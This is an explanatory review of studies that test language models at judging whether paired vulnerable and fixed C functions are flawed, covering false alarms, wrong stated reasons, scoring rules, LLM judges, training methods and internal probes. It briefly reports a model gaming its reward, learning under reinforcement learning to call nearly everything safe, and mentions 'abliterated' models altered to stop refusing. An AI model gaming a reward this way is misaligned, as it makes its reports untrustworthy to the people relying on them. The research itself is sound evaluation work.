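Many companies run a conventional static-analysis tool and pass its output to a language model, which might repeat the tool's false alarms. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) tested how models respond to such warnings, using 916 PrimeVul pairs in total and eleven configurations of models from four Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu AI (GLM) and Moonshot AI (Kimi).

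Liu and Gao wrote their own analysis program so they would know which notes were true. For each risky operation in a function, such as a copy or a division, the program lists the checks that protect the operation and anything the function fails to guarantee. In the repaired C program, one true note would be that the length check comes before the copy. To create a false alarm, they told the model that such a check was missing or gave no protection. The model could disprove the note by reading the function.

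Compared with true notes about the same operations, notes that raised a false alarm increased the share of fixed functions judged correctly from 67% to 79% for DeepSeek's model without reasoning, and from 37% to 55% for a DeepSeek model with reasoning. Each comparison covers 67 functions, so the 12-point rise represents eight functions, but none changed in the other direction. In the other configurations, the changes were smaller or could have been due to chance. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

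The answers suggest why. When given a note that a check was missing, the models often went to the line in question, found the check and answered that the note was wrong. The DeepSeek model without reasoning disputed the note in 78 of 97 answers. However, qwen-plus still called the function vulnerable in 14 of the 35 cases where it disputed a false alarm.

Part of the effect may come from a general tendency to reject warnings, including justified ones. When Liu and Gao asked the same DeepSeek model to check each note separately, it rejected 79% of the false alarms, but also 45% of the true concerns. The experiment was also easier than real use, because the evidence against a false alarm was always in the function, while a real tool's false alarm often depends on code in another file.

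False reassurances instead led several models to detect fewer real flaws. Liu and Gao recommend checking a tool's guarantees in a separate step before a model relies on them.

The results on false alarms seem to conflict with those of Shahriar and colleagues, who found that telling DeepSeek V3.1 an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable raised its false-positive rate from 28% to 39%. Liu and Gao attribute the difference to their notes, which made a specific claim that a model could check, whereas a bare verdict gives it nothing to look up. That seems plausible, and it fits with what happened when ZeroPath demanded evidence. But the two studies differed in other ways too, and nobody has yet varied the differences one at a time. Liu and Gao let their models reason step by step, while the other study limited them to ten words of explanation, and the two studies measured the change from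 different starting points.

Giving the models every correct note improved accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Notes limited to the operations that the fix touched helped the DeepSeek model with reasoning clear 13 percentage points more of the fixed functions, but it also found slightly fewer of the vulnerable ones.

Liu and Gao also give a reason to be careful with any ranking of prompts, including ZeroPath's. One rewording, meant to make models question the notes, improved accuracy under false reassurances by 18 points on the functions the researchers had used to choose it as the best of four. On new functions, the gain was about 8 points and no longer statistically significant. ZeroPath compared its four prompts on a single set of pairs. The large drop in findings on fixed code when it asked for evidence would probably appear again in a second test, but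 the small differences between the other three prompts might not.

In a pilot experiment from the same study that is relevant to the verification agent, Liu and Gao asked a DeepSeek model to reconsider its verdicts on 30 pairs in light of the concerns their program had listed. The model changed seven verdicts, five of them on fixed functions that it had correctly cleared and now labeled vulnerable.

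## Checking the stated reason as well as the verdict

An auditor can flag a vulnerable function for a flaw that isn't there. Researchers can therefore learn about false alarms even from vulnerable code by comparing the auditor's explanation with the real flaw.

### An early test that checked explanations

Ullah, Han and colleagues tested eight models on 228 pieces of C and Python code in *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?* (December 2023). They later retitled the paper *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* and named the test SecLLMHolmes. They wrote 48 of the programs themselves, as 24 pairs of vulnerable and patched code, and took 30 samples from 15 real CVEs published in 2023. The other 150 are altered versions, for example with different function names. Every prompt named the type of flaw to look for.

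In one experiment, the researchers asked each question ten times, using six prompts and two pairs, one with an out-of-bounds write and one with an SQL injection. Every model changed its answer on at least one question, even though the temperature, which controls how random the output is, was low. GPT-4 found the out-of-bounds write in six of ten runs when the prompt called it a helpful assistant, but in only one of ten when the prompt called it a security expert.

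Ullah and colleagues report high false-positive rates for all the models but give no overall figure. The repeated runs allow a rough calculation for the five best models, each of which had 120 runs on vulnerable code and 120 on patched code. The last column of the table comes from a larger experiment with all 48 hand-written programs and 17 prompts.

| Model | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Net score | Correct verdicts with a wrong reason |
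|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% | 13% | 54 | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58% | 18% | 40 | 8% |
| PaLM 2, chat version | 85% | 53% | 32 | 7% |
| PaLM 2, code version | 74% | 43% | 31 | 6% |
| Code Llama 34B | 96% | 86% | 10 | 8% |

GPT-4 looks good here, but the false-positive rates come from only two patched programs. On two harder pairs, GPT-4 answered "vulnerable" in all 240 runs, half of them on patched code, so its false-positive rate there was 100%.

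One of these harder patched programs looks up a user in a database. It keeps the username and password separate from the text of the query, so that the database library can insert them safely. GPT-4 incorrectly flagged the program as putting them into the query unsanitised. The printed code does mistakenly pass the query text and the inputs to the library as a single argument, which would probably cause an error. But that mistake wouldn't let an attacker inject anything, so GPT-4's answer was still wrong.

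A correct verdict can hide the same kind of mistake, as it did with the code version of PaLM 2. One vulnerable program replaces special characters in a text with longer codes. It rejects any text of 32 characters or more and reserves four bytes per character, but the code for an ampersand takes five. The model correctly called the program vulnerable, but its stated reason was that the program never checks the length of the text. The program does check the length, on the line after the one that reserves the memory.

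Across the five models, 145 of 2,386 correct verdicts (6%) came with a wrong reason. The share is probably higher on real code, because most of these programs were short and built around a single flaw, and the prompt told the model which type of flaw to look for.

### Real vulnerabilities with confirmed causes

In 2026, Lu and colleagues tested ten models on real vulnerabilities and found a share five times as high, 30.3%. They used PrimeVul and two similar datasets, and gave the models each function along with the code that calls it, the functions it calls, and the relevant type definitions and global variables.

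GPT-5 first drafted a root cause for each flaw from the CVE description, the patch and the developers' discussions. The researchers kept only 114 CVEs whose causes people had confirmed. In 100 cases, two of the researchers worked out the cause without seeing GPT-5's draft, and their answer matched the draft every time. In the other 14, the evidence conflicted and the researchers decided the cause themselves.

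The models ranged from Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. Each judged the vulnerable and the fixed version of every sample with both prompts, first without and then with the type of flaw named. This produced 4,560 answers in total. GPT-5 compared each stated cause with the confirmed one. It accepted differences in wording, but rejected answers that named the wrong variable, function or check, left out an essential step, or were too general.

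Using the same model to draft the answer key and mark the answers is risky, so the human checks matter. When the researchers read 400 of the judged answers, they disagreed with 9% of GPT-5's rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances.

The models gave 2,394 correct verdicts, and GPT-5 rejected the stated cause in 725 of them (30.3%). If GPT-5's error rates apply here too, the true share of correct verdicts with a wrong cause is about 29%. Naming the type of flaw lowered the share GPT-5 rejected from 34.6% to 26.1%.

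The 2,394 correct verdicts include fixed functions that a model correctly cleared, so the 30.3% is not the share of detected flaws with a wrong explanation. Grok-4 had 128 correct verdicts with the first prompt, more than the 114 vulnerable samples in the test. Among detected flaws alone, the share with a wrong explanation can be much higher. Llama 3.1 flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable samples with the first prompt but named the right cause in fewer than 10%, so at least seven in eight of its detections had a wrong reason.

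The verdicts were barely better than guesses. Together, the ten models got 51% right with the first prompt and 54% with the second, for net scores of about 3 and 7.

Every model correctly judged and explained both the vulnerable and fixed versions in fewer than 30% of pairs. This doesn't support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that a model that has identified a flaw fails to understand the fix more than 70% of the time, because the failures also include pairs in which the model never identified the flaw. If a model found the right cause in half of the pairs and got both versions right in 30%, it would have understood the fix in 60% of the cases where it found the flaw.

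### The wrong line of code

The paper opens with an answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't one of the ten models. The answer is about a function that turns a network connection's address into text. The function's real flaw is an out-of-bounds read caused by a call to `strncpy`, a C routine that copies text up to a stated length. A few lines later, the function calls `sprintf`, which writes formatted text into memory without checking how much room there is.

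Claude correctly called the function vulnerable but blamed the `sprintf` call. It described the `strncpy` call as a partial protection and "good practice". This answer fits the routines' reputations better than it fits the code, since programmers often learn to distrust `sprintf` and to prefer `strncpy` over older copying routines.

A developer who trusted the report would rewrite the harmless `sprintf` line and leave the flawed `strncpy` call in place. A patch that corrected only the `strncpy` call would leave the `sprintf` line unchanged, so the same complaint about the patched code would be a false alarm. A yes-or-no test would mark the first answer correct and the second wrong, although the model made the same mistake both times.

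### Twelve kinds of faulty reasoning

Lu and colleagues sorted the faulty explanations among their 400 answers into twelve types. The examples below are invented and show what each error might look like if an auditor read the repaired C program with the length check.

| Group | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Looking at the wrong code | The report discusses how the program prints the name and never mentions the copy |
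| Reading the code | Data flow | It confuses the checked name with another, unchecked text |
| | Control flow | It assumes that the copy still runs after the check fails |
| | Logic within a function | It misreads the comparison and thinks that a 70-byte name passes |
| | Logic across functions | It misunderstands what the function that reads the name returns |
| Argument | Ignored counter-evidence | It cites the block and the copy but leaves out the check |
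| | Surface feature taken for a cause | It reports an overflow simply because the program copies memory |
| | False premise | It assumes that the copying routine doubles every character |
| | Contradiction | It says that the check works, then that a long name gets through |
| Generation | Fabrication | It describes a second copy that doesn't exist |
| | Over-inference | It builds an attack out of a dozen practically impossible steps |
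| | Boilerplate | It gives general advice about memory safety in place of an argument |

GPT-5 then labelled all 2,846 answers whose stated cause it had rejected, and could give one answer several labels. Its labels agreed fairly well with the researchers' (a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Errors of reading and argument were the most common in all ten models. DeepSeek-V3 ignored counter-evidence in 109 of its 456 answers. Fabrication was less common, and often even less so in the more advanced models. Grok-4 fabricated something in 21 of its 456.

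One error often led to another. A model that misreads the order in which the code runs will then argue from a false premise, and a judge may label both errors. This makes misreading harder to separate from bad argument, but hardly affects the comparison with fabrication.

### How many false alarms are hallucinations

The 2,846 answers include missed flaws and correct verdicts with wrong reasons, so they aren't a count of false alarms. But Huang and colleagues found similar reasoning errors behind false alarms on fixed functions. In one of their models, misread execution order and mistakes about library functions accounted for half of the false alarms. Several of AISLE's models also wrongly inferred that a negative length could get past FreeBSD's new check.

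Most false alarms therefore seem to be reasoning errors, and only some are inventions. Most of these reasoning errors still count as hallucinations in the broad sense.

A simple program can filter out false alarms that cite invented variables or functions, but not those that overlook a check in the code. Rejecting those requires the same analysis that the auditor got wrong.

Names and other surface features also contribute to the errors. Ullah and colleagues took 12 patched programs and renamed their functions `vulnerable_func`, which doesn't affect whether the code is safe. With the best of its prompts that included worked examples, GPT-4 went from right to wrong on three of the programs, and the chat version of PaLM 2 did so on five.

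Lu and colleagues ran a broader test on 100 programs from the Juliet suite. After removing comments and names that gave away the answer, they changed variable names and added dead code without changing what the programs do. They scored the models with a version of F1 that counts a detection only if the reason is right. The score fell by an average of 27 points with the basic prompt, and by 14 or 15 points when the prompt named the type of flaw. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 69 to 23 with the basic prompt, but only from 96 to 80 with the prompt that named the flaw type.

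### Four rules for counting a false alarm

When a tester has the reasons as well as the verdicts, it is not obvious which reports on fixed code should count as false alarms. Ding and colleagues counted every "vulnerable" verdict. ZeroPath checked whether Opus listed any flaw in the fixed code, and separately whether it listed flaws that it had not listed before the fix.

*From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) uses a much more lenient rule in OpenVul, a set of data, models and training code for detecting vulnerabilities. A language model judges each report by comparing it with the CVE. A report on vulnerable code succeeds only if it names the right cause, and a report on fixed code counts as a false alarm only if it claims that the repaired flaw is still there. AISLE used a similar rule when it tested nano-analyzer.

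The fourth rule, from Lu and colleagues, counts a "vulnerable" verdict on fixed code as a false alarm only if the judge finds the auditor's reason wrong. If the auditor correctly explains the fix or raises a reasonable concern about something else, the answer counts as a correct clearance despite its verdict.

The table applies each rule to the three wrong or doubtful reports on the repaired C program introduced at the start: the invented double release of memory, the claim that a long name still overflows the block, and the worry that the calling code might reuse the previous visitor's name.

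| What counts as a false alarm | "Releases memory twice" (invented) | "A long name still overflows" (wrong inference) | "The caller may reuse the old name" (defensible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any "vulnerable" verdict | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm |
| Any finding | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm |
| Only the repaired flaw | Correct | False alarm | Correct |
| A verdict whose reason is also wrong | Probably a false alarm | False alarm | Correct |

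The invented flaw is the clearest hallucination of the three, yet it counts as correct under the OpenVul rule. If the auditor had also found the overflow in the original program, the pair would be pair-correct.

The "probably" in the last row comes from an ambiguity in the rule. Lu and colleagues add a note that excuses an answer if it leaves out the repaired flaw, as the invented answer does. But they also tell the judge to reject any answer that names a different cause. The judge seems to have followed the stricter instruction, because only 14 of the 400 answers the researchers read were in the excused group. That number would probably have been much larger if every unrelated complaint about fixed code had qualified.

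The choice of rule may explain some large differences between published results. With a neutral prompt, Shahriar and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1 flagged 28% of PrimeVul's fixed functions. In the OpenVul test, which includes PrimeVul functions, the same model flagged the repaired flaw as still present in only 5.5%. The prompts and the surrounding code also differed, so the rule can't explain the whole gap. However, the two percentages measure different things and aren't directly comparable.

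Li and colleagues have a good reason to be lenient. They know that the developers repaired one flaw, but not whether the function has others, and they acknowledge that their rule gives an upper limit on precision. But under this rule, an auditor that answered every question with the same invented flaw would have a false-positive rate of zero. Its detection rate would also be zero, but a reader who looked only at false positives would think it made no mistakes.

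A tester could easily report two numbers for fixed functions. The share that the model calls vulnerable for any reason is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, since some of the reported flaws may be real. The share in which the model claims the repaired flaw is still present is a lower limit, provided the patch worked. Someone has to read the reports to find the true rate between these limits.

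### How far to trust the judge

The rules that cover reasons depend on a judge, usually another language model. Li and colleagues compared the decisions of three candidate judges with their own reading of 400 answers about vulnerable functions. GPT-4.1 mini accepted 59 wrong answers, mostly because those answers named the right type of flaw, or a similar one, and the model didn't check the argument closely. GPT-OSS-20b made five errors and GPT-OSS-120b made one.

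GPT-OSS-120b made one error in 400, but the answers it judged came from Qwen3-4B, a small model that rarely finds the right cause, so a judge that rejected every answer would have been right about nine times in ten. More importantly for false alarms, the check included no fixed functions, so it doesn't show how reliably GPT-OSS-120b can tell a claim about the repaired flaw from a claim about something else in the same code.

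When Li and colleagues had a second judge from another developer grade their best model's answers, the share of correct pairs hardly changed, from 21.1% to 20.9%. The result therefore doesn't depend on the quirks of a single judge, though the two judges could share a weakness.

Matching CWE numbers is a poor substitute for using a judge, although it takes less work. In another sample, Qwen3-4B flagged 138 vulnerable functions. It gave an acceptable CWE for 16 of them, but in nine of those 16 the explanation was unrelated to the real flaw. Among the other 122, about eight explanations were right even though the CWE was wrong. Only about 15 of the 138 detections, or 11%, therefore identified the right cause.

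### Training on checked reasoning

If most false alarms come from faulty reasoning, training a model on better reasoning should reduce them. Lu and colleagues tried this with DAGVUL, a method that requires the model to write its analysis as a graph in which each step names the earlier steps it depends on. The first steps may state only facts from the code, such as the size of a block. The last step must conclude either that an attack works or that a safeguard stops it.

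The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 8,157 such analyses, about half of which covered patched code. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended on a complete graph and a correct conclusion.

In the reported tests, DAGVUL cut the false-alarm rate by an average of 24.79% compared with the alternatives. The table shows the results for one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on 57 vulnerable and 57 fixed samples from SVEN when the prompt didn't name the type of flaw. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

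| Version of Qwen3-8B | Flaws found for the right reason | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain question | 31 | 27 |
| Untrained, step-by-step reasoning | 44 | 33 |
| Trained on ordinary step-by-step explanations | 49 | 46 |
| DAGVUL | 33 | 3 (of 56) |

This result is better than those from most of the prompt changes. DAGVUL found about as many flaws as the untrained model did when asked a plain question, but it raised far fewer false alarms, so the model hadn't just become less willing to flag code. By contrast, training on ordinary explanations added five detections and 13 false alarms compared with step-by-step reasoning alone.

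The test is small, however, and SVEN covers only a few common types of flaw. The result with the other prompt is also less certain, because the published percentages for Qwen3-8B with DAGVUL fit a total of only 76 answers out of 114. Lu and colleagues say they leave out answers without a readable conclusion, which seems to have removed a third of the answers here.

Li and colleagues trained the even smaller Qwen3-4B and found that the results depended heavily on how the training explanations were produced. Some earlier projects showed a stronger model the correct answer and asked it to write an analysis that led there. A model trained on such analyses learned to cite CVE numbers and types of flaw that had no basis in the code. The researchers got about three times as many correct pairs when the stronger model solved each case unaided and they kept only the analyses that reached the right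 cause. Huang and colleagues had used explanations written from the correct answer, which may be one reason their training helped so little.

Li and colleagues' reinforcement learning worked only when a judge checked the model's explanation. When they rewarded the model for naming the right CWE, it learned to call nearly everything safe, because that answer was correct for half of the samples and easier to get right than a specific CWE. Rewarding correct yes-or-no verdicts left the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning.

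| | Qwen3-4B, untrained | Qwen3-4B after OpenVul training | DeepSeek V3.1, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-correct | 7.5% | 21.1% | 22.5% |
| Detection rate | 8.6% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| Fixed functions in which the model still reported the repaired flaw | 4.9% | 10.0% | 5.5% |
| Net score | 3.7 | 16.0 | 20.6 |

After OpenVul's training, the model distinguished vulnerable code from fixed code much better, and almost as well as a far larger model. But it also reported repaired flaws as still present twice as often. Its detection improved more than its false alarms worsened, whereas DAGVUL's gain came almost entirely from fewer false alarms.

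The OpenVul figures also leave out every unrelated flaw that the model reported in fixed code. If the judge applied the same lenient rule during training, the model would have received the full reward for a fixed function even when it invented an unrelated flaw, so training would not have discouraged these false reports.

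## Sixty-eight models under one protocol

Each study of vulnerable and fixed code uses its own prompt, code pairs and counting rule, so it is hard to tell whether two scores differ because of the models or the test. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (September 2026), Cichoń and Dmitruk ran 68 models under the same conditions and then changed one condition at a time.

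Seven of the models ran through online services: Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek R1 and V3.2, Qwen3 Coder and the small Qwen3-8B. These models judged 200 pairs from each of PrimeVul, VulnPatchPairs, PairVul (a set from the Linux kernel) and JitVul (pairs linked to CVEs), and 33 pairs from SecLLMHolmes. They also judged 1,000 pairs drawn from a pool of 5,705 that Cichoń and Dmitruk had assembled. For half of those 1,000, someone had reproduced the flaw by running the program. The other 61 models, all open and with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, judged only the 1,000 pooled pairs.

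Each model was prompted to act as a security analyst and decide whether a function contained "a memory-safety or security vulnerability". It had to put its verdict on the first line and then justify it briefly. Each model judged every function three times at a temperature of 0.7, and the majority verdict counted.

### What a program would score without reading the code

Suppose a program flags each function with probability p, regardless of what the function contains, and judges the two sides of a pair independently. It flags both sides with probability p² and clears both with probability (1 − p)². It gets the pair right, flagging the vulnerable side and clearing the fixed one, with probability p(1 − p), and gets it backwards with the same probability. Cichoń and Dmitruk use this program as their null model, which gives the score to expect from an auditor that cannot tell the sides apart.

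| Flag rate p | Pair-correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1% | 81% | 9% | 0 | 0.17 |
| 50% (a coin) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 9% | 81% | 1% | 9% | 0 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.67 |

Only three of the 68 models got more pairs right than the coin's 25%, but the other 65 aren't necessarily worse than guessing. A program that flags code at random with probability p gets p(1 − p) of pairs right on average, which is highest when p is 50%, as with a coin. A program that always answers "vulnerable" gets no pairs right, even though its answers are no less informed than the coin's. The net score, which subtracts reversed pairs from correct ones, avoids this problem because the two rates are equal for random guessing at any p, so the expected score is always zero.

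### GPT-5.2, worked through

On the 1,000 pooled pairs, GPT-5.2 got 11.1% right, flagged both sides of 81.9%, cleared both sides of 5.1% and reversed 1.9%. The usual rates follow:

- detection rate: 11.1 + 81.9 = 93.0%
- false-positive rate: 81.9 + 1.9 = 83.8%
- precision: 93.0 / (93.0 + 83.8) = 52.6%
- F1: 2 × 0.526 × 0.930 / (0.526 + 0.930) = 0.67
- net score: 11.1 − 1.9 = 9.2

The F1 is the highest of the seven models, and the net score is the fifth highest. The false-positive rate is close to the 86% that Shahriar and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2 on PrimeVul with a different prompt.

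GPT-5.2 flagged 88.4% of all the functions. It got 11.1% of pairs right and reversed 1.9%. A program that flagged functions at random at the same rate would get 10.3% of pairs right and reverse another 10.3%. GPT-5.2's advantage over random flagging is therefore mostly that it reversed fewer pairs, which a tester who reported only pair-correct would miss.

The net score is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, so a tester could calculate it from any collection of vulnerable and safe functions, paired or not. With pairs, though, a gap between the rates has to come from what the commit changed. Pairs also show how often a model judges both versions of a function correctly, which can't be worked out from the two rates alone. GPT-5.2's rates would allow a pair-correct share anywhere from 9.2% to 16.2%. Pairing also reduces the uncertainty in the net score, since the same functions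 appear on both sides of the comparison. For GPT-5.2, the 95% interval is about ±2.2 points with pairs and would be about ±2.8 with unrelated functions.

### How F1 ranks the seven models

The table gives the results on the pooled pairs in percent, apart from F1. The detection and false-positive rates follow from the four outcomes.

| Model | P-C | P-V | P-B | P-R | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Net score | F1 |
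|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 78.4 | 56.7 | 21.7 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 71.0 | 55.2 | 15.8 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17.3 | 67.0 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 12.6 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 65.0 | 55.5 | 9.5 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 93.0 | 83.8 | 9.2 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 10.2 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 51.3 | 44.5 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
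| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.2 | 67.4 | 18.8 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 73.0 | 2.6 | 0.61 |

Qwen3-8B got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8, but it also reversed six times as many. When Opus gave different answers on the two sides of a pair, they were the right way round 90% of the time. The figure was 65% for Qwen3-8B and 59% for DeepSeek V3.2.

Seven models tested on six sets of pairs give 42 results. Across these results, the rank correlation between F1 and the share of pairs with both sides flagged is +0.86, where +1 would mean that both measures rank the results in the same order. The rank correlation between F1 and the pair-correct share is +0.16, with an interval that includes zero. In every set, the model with the highest F1 and the model with the highest pair-correct share were different.

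The algebra explains most of this. If p is the share of all functions that a model flags and s is its net score as a fraction, then on a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions

F1 = (2p + s) / (1 + 2p).

The seven models' flag rates range from 48% to 88%, and that difference alone raises F1 from 0.49 to 0.64. Their net scores range from 0.03 to 0.22, which changes F1 by only about 0.08. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for models that can barely tell the two sides apart. A perfect auditor would have a flag rate of 0.5, a net score of 1 and an F1 of 1. If several models came close to that on a test, F1 would mostly reflect skill.

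Cichoń and Dmitruk also report a median difference of 0.44 between F1 and pair-correct on the same answers, and list it beside the much smaller effects of other choices. This comparison means little because F1 and pair-correct are on different scales. The change in the ranking is better evidence of the metric's effect.

### Six sets of pairs

Each cell gives the pair-correct share, with the net score in brackets.

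| Pairs | Grok 4.3 | Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 Coder | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 18 (14) | 9 (5) | 17 (14) | 17 (6) | 8 (7) | 7 (5) | 7 (−3) |
| VulnPatchPairs | 15 (9) | 13 (10) | 12 (2) | 13 (4) | 8 (2) | 12 (5) | 9 (1) |
| PairVul | 18 (11) | 19 (15) | 18 (8) | 14 (2) | 12 (5) | 6 (6) | 15 (7) |
| JitVul | 17 (13) | 12 (8) | 15 (10) | 23 (17) | 9 (7) | 10 (4) | 11 (7) |
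| SecLLMHolmes | 9 (0) | 15 (15) | 12 (9) | 24 (15) | 6 (3) | 9 (3) | 12 (9) |
| Pooled | 25 (22) | 18 (16) | 17 (13) | 21 (9) | 11 (9) | 10 (7) | 8 (3) |
| Mean net score | 11.4 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-4 have about the same net score on PrimeVul, at 5 and 4.6. Opus scored 9%, below GPT-4's 12.9% in 2024, mostly because it changes its answer between the two sides of a pair less often.

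The six sets roughly agree on which models are better, more than they would by chance, but they can't reliably rank models with similar scores. With 200 pairs, the intervals around pair-correct are about ±5 points. Cichoń and Dmitruk compared neighbouring models in each of the six rankings, 36 comparisons in all, and found only three differences larger than chance could explain.

### The same answer on both sides

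For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% interval around the net score on the pooled pairs includes zero. All 37 are open models, and their flag rates range from 3% to 100%. The interval is entirely above zero for 30 models, including the seven online ones, and entirely below zero for one, which is about what chance would produce among so many models with no skill.

The models differed somewhat from the random program, however. They flagged both sides, or cleared both sides, more often than their flag rates predict, with a median excess of 5.5 points for each. For 64 of the 68 models, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the model judged the two sides independently. Three of the other four flagged practically everything, so their answers varied too little to test.

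Cichoń and Dmitruk's conclusion that the text common to the vulnerable and fixed versions determines the verdict is too strong for the 30 models that did respond to the fix. Matching answers aren't a fault in themselves, because any reviewer finds some functions more suspicious than others. If the chance of a flag varies from function to function, the both-flagged share rises above p² by exactly the variance, so an excess of 5.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 23 points. The same variation lowers the pair-correct and reversed shares by equal amounts, so a consistent auditor will tend to score below a coin flip unless it can recognise the fix. The real failing is that repairing the flaw had no measurable effect on the verdict for more than half of the models.

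### What distinguished the better open models

| Open model | P-C | P-V | P-B | P-R | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.7 | 51.8 | 19.2 | 4.2 | 20.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 21.3 | 55.1 | 15.0 | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.1 | 26.4 | 47.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B after OpenVul training | 4.4 | 92.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B | 2.2 | 1.2 | 95.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.4 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

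Fifteen open models had a net score above 5, and the best of them matched Grok 4.3. All but one of the fifteen, Gemma 4 26B, reason in writing before they give the verdict line. The prompt may have put models that don't reason first at a disadvantage, because they have to give a verdict on the first line and justify it afterwards. Eleven of the fifteen are built on Qwen models, so the model family may matter as much as the reasoning.

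Liu and Gao told every model to reason step by step before its verdict, and in their test built-in reasoning brought no such advantage. Without notes from a tool, DeepSeek's model without built-in reasoning flagged 45% of the vulnerable functions and about 27% of the fixed ones. The version with reasoning flagged more of both, 78% and about 60%, but was no better at telling them apart.

Training for security work didn't help in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test. Seven models with such training had net scores between −3 and +4. One was Qwen3-4B after OpenVul's reinforcement learning, which Li and colleagues had found much better than the untrained model at telling vulnerable code from fixed code. Here the training raised its false-positive rate from 35% to 94%. Li and colleagues had not counted reports of unrelated flaws, and the new result suggests that the model produces many of them. Differences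 from training in the prompt and the amount of surrounding code may also have contributed.

The test also included eight "abliterated" models, which are altered to stop them refusing requests. In seven of the eight, the net score stayed within 3.5 points of the original's, but the flag rate could change a lot. The altered Qwen3-4B cleared both sides of 74% of pairs, compared with 47% for the original. A change unrelated to code analysis can therefore make a model flag code far less or far more often.

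### Reading the verdict, and running out of room

A program read the verdict from the first line of each answer. Some other studies have a language model read the whole answer and decide what it concluded, so Cichoń and Dmitruk also tried that with three judges. For the typical model, pair-correct changed by 0.1 points.

Using the judges' classifications instead of the verdict line changed the pair-correct share a great deal for a few models. The abliterated GPT-OSS-20b wrote "vulnerable" on the verdict line for both sides of 99% of pairs, but the judges classified more than a third of its answers as reaching a different conclusion. This raised its pair-correct share from 0.6% to between 16% and 18%. GPT-5.2's share fell from 11.1% to 6.4% under one judge, GPT-OSS-120b, which tended to classify "not vulnerable" answers as "vulnerable", mostly on fixed code.

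Judges also assigned verdicts to answers that contained none. Grok 4.3, serving as a judge, labeled all 86 empty answers it received "not vulnerable."

The last condition was the maximum length of an answer. PrimeVul's published settings stop a model after 1,024 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). At that limit, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19.3% of its answers. At 32,768 tokens, it always gave a verdict. Its pair-correct share rose from 6.7% to 8.9% with the longer limit, but the comparison covers only 90 pairs, and the interval for the change runs from −2.2 to +6.7 points. A gain of 6.7 points would be as large as many of the differences between models, so this result does not rule out a meaningful effect.

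### A signal inside the model

As a language model reads a function, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations from functions already labeled vulnerable or fixed. It shows whether the activations contain information that separates the two, even if the model's written answer doesn't reflect it.

Cichoń and Dmitruk averaged the activations over each function, trained a probe for every layer, and tested it on projects not used in its training. They then checked how often the probe scored the vulnerable side of a pair higher than the fixed side, where guessing gets 50%. For six models that they examined closely, the probes got 81% or 82%. The same models' written verdicts got between 50% and 57%, with ties counted as half right. Scores based on how strongly each model's output favoured "yes"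 when it was asked if the code was vulnerable were no better, at 45% to 55%.

Most of the 81% could come from differences in code length. Fixes usually add code, and the fixed version is longer in 87.5% of pairs. A rule that calls the shorter version vulnerable would therefore beat every probe without reading the code.

To control for length, Cichoń and Dmitruk looked at the 564 pairs whose two versions differ in length by less than 5%. The median probe still ranked 78% correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier that only counts words and symbols, so length doesn't fully explain the probes' accuracy. But on the 125 pairs where the patch made the function shorter, the median fell to 55%. The probes had mainly learned to recognise code that fixes tend to add, such as an extra check.

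This suggests that the probes detect what a repair looks like more than what a flaw looks like. Their accuracy on the full set also varied little across the 67 models with usable activations, from 76% to 83%, although the models' verdicts differed widely. A signal that is equally easy to read from weak and strong models probably has more to do with the pairs than with any model's understanding of security. Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't test whether the models use the signal, which would require altering the activations and checking whether the verdicts changed.

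Ranking two versions of a function is also easier than judging one. An auditor on a real project sees a single function and has to decide whether to flag it, and the study doesn't report how well the probes would do that.

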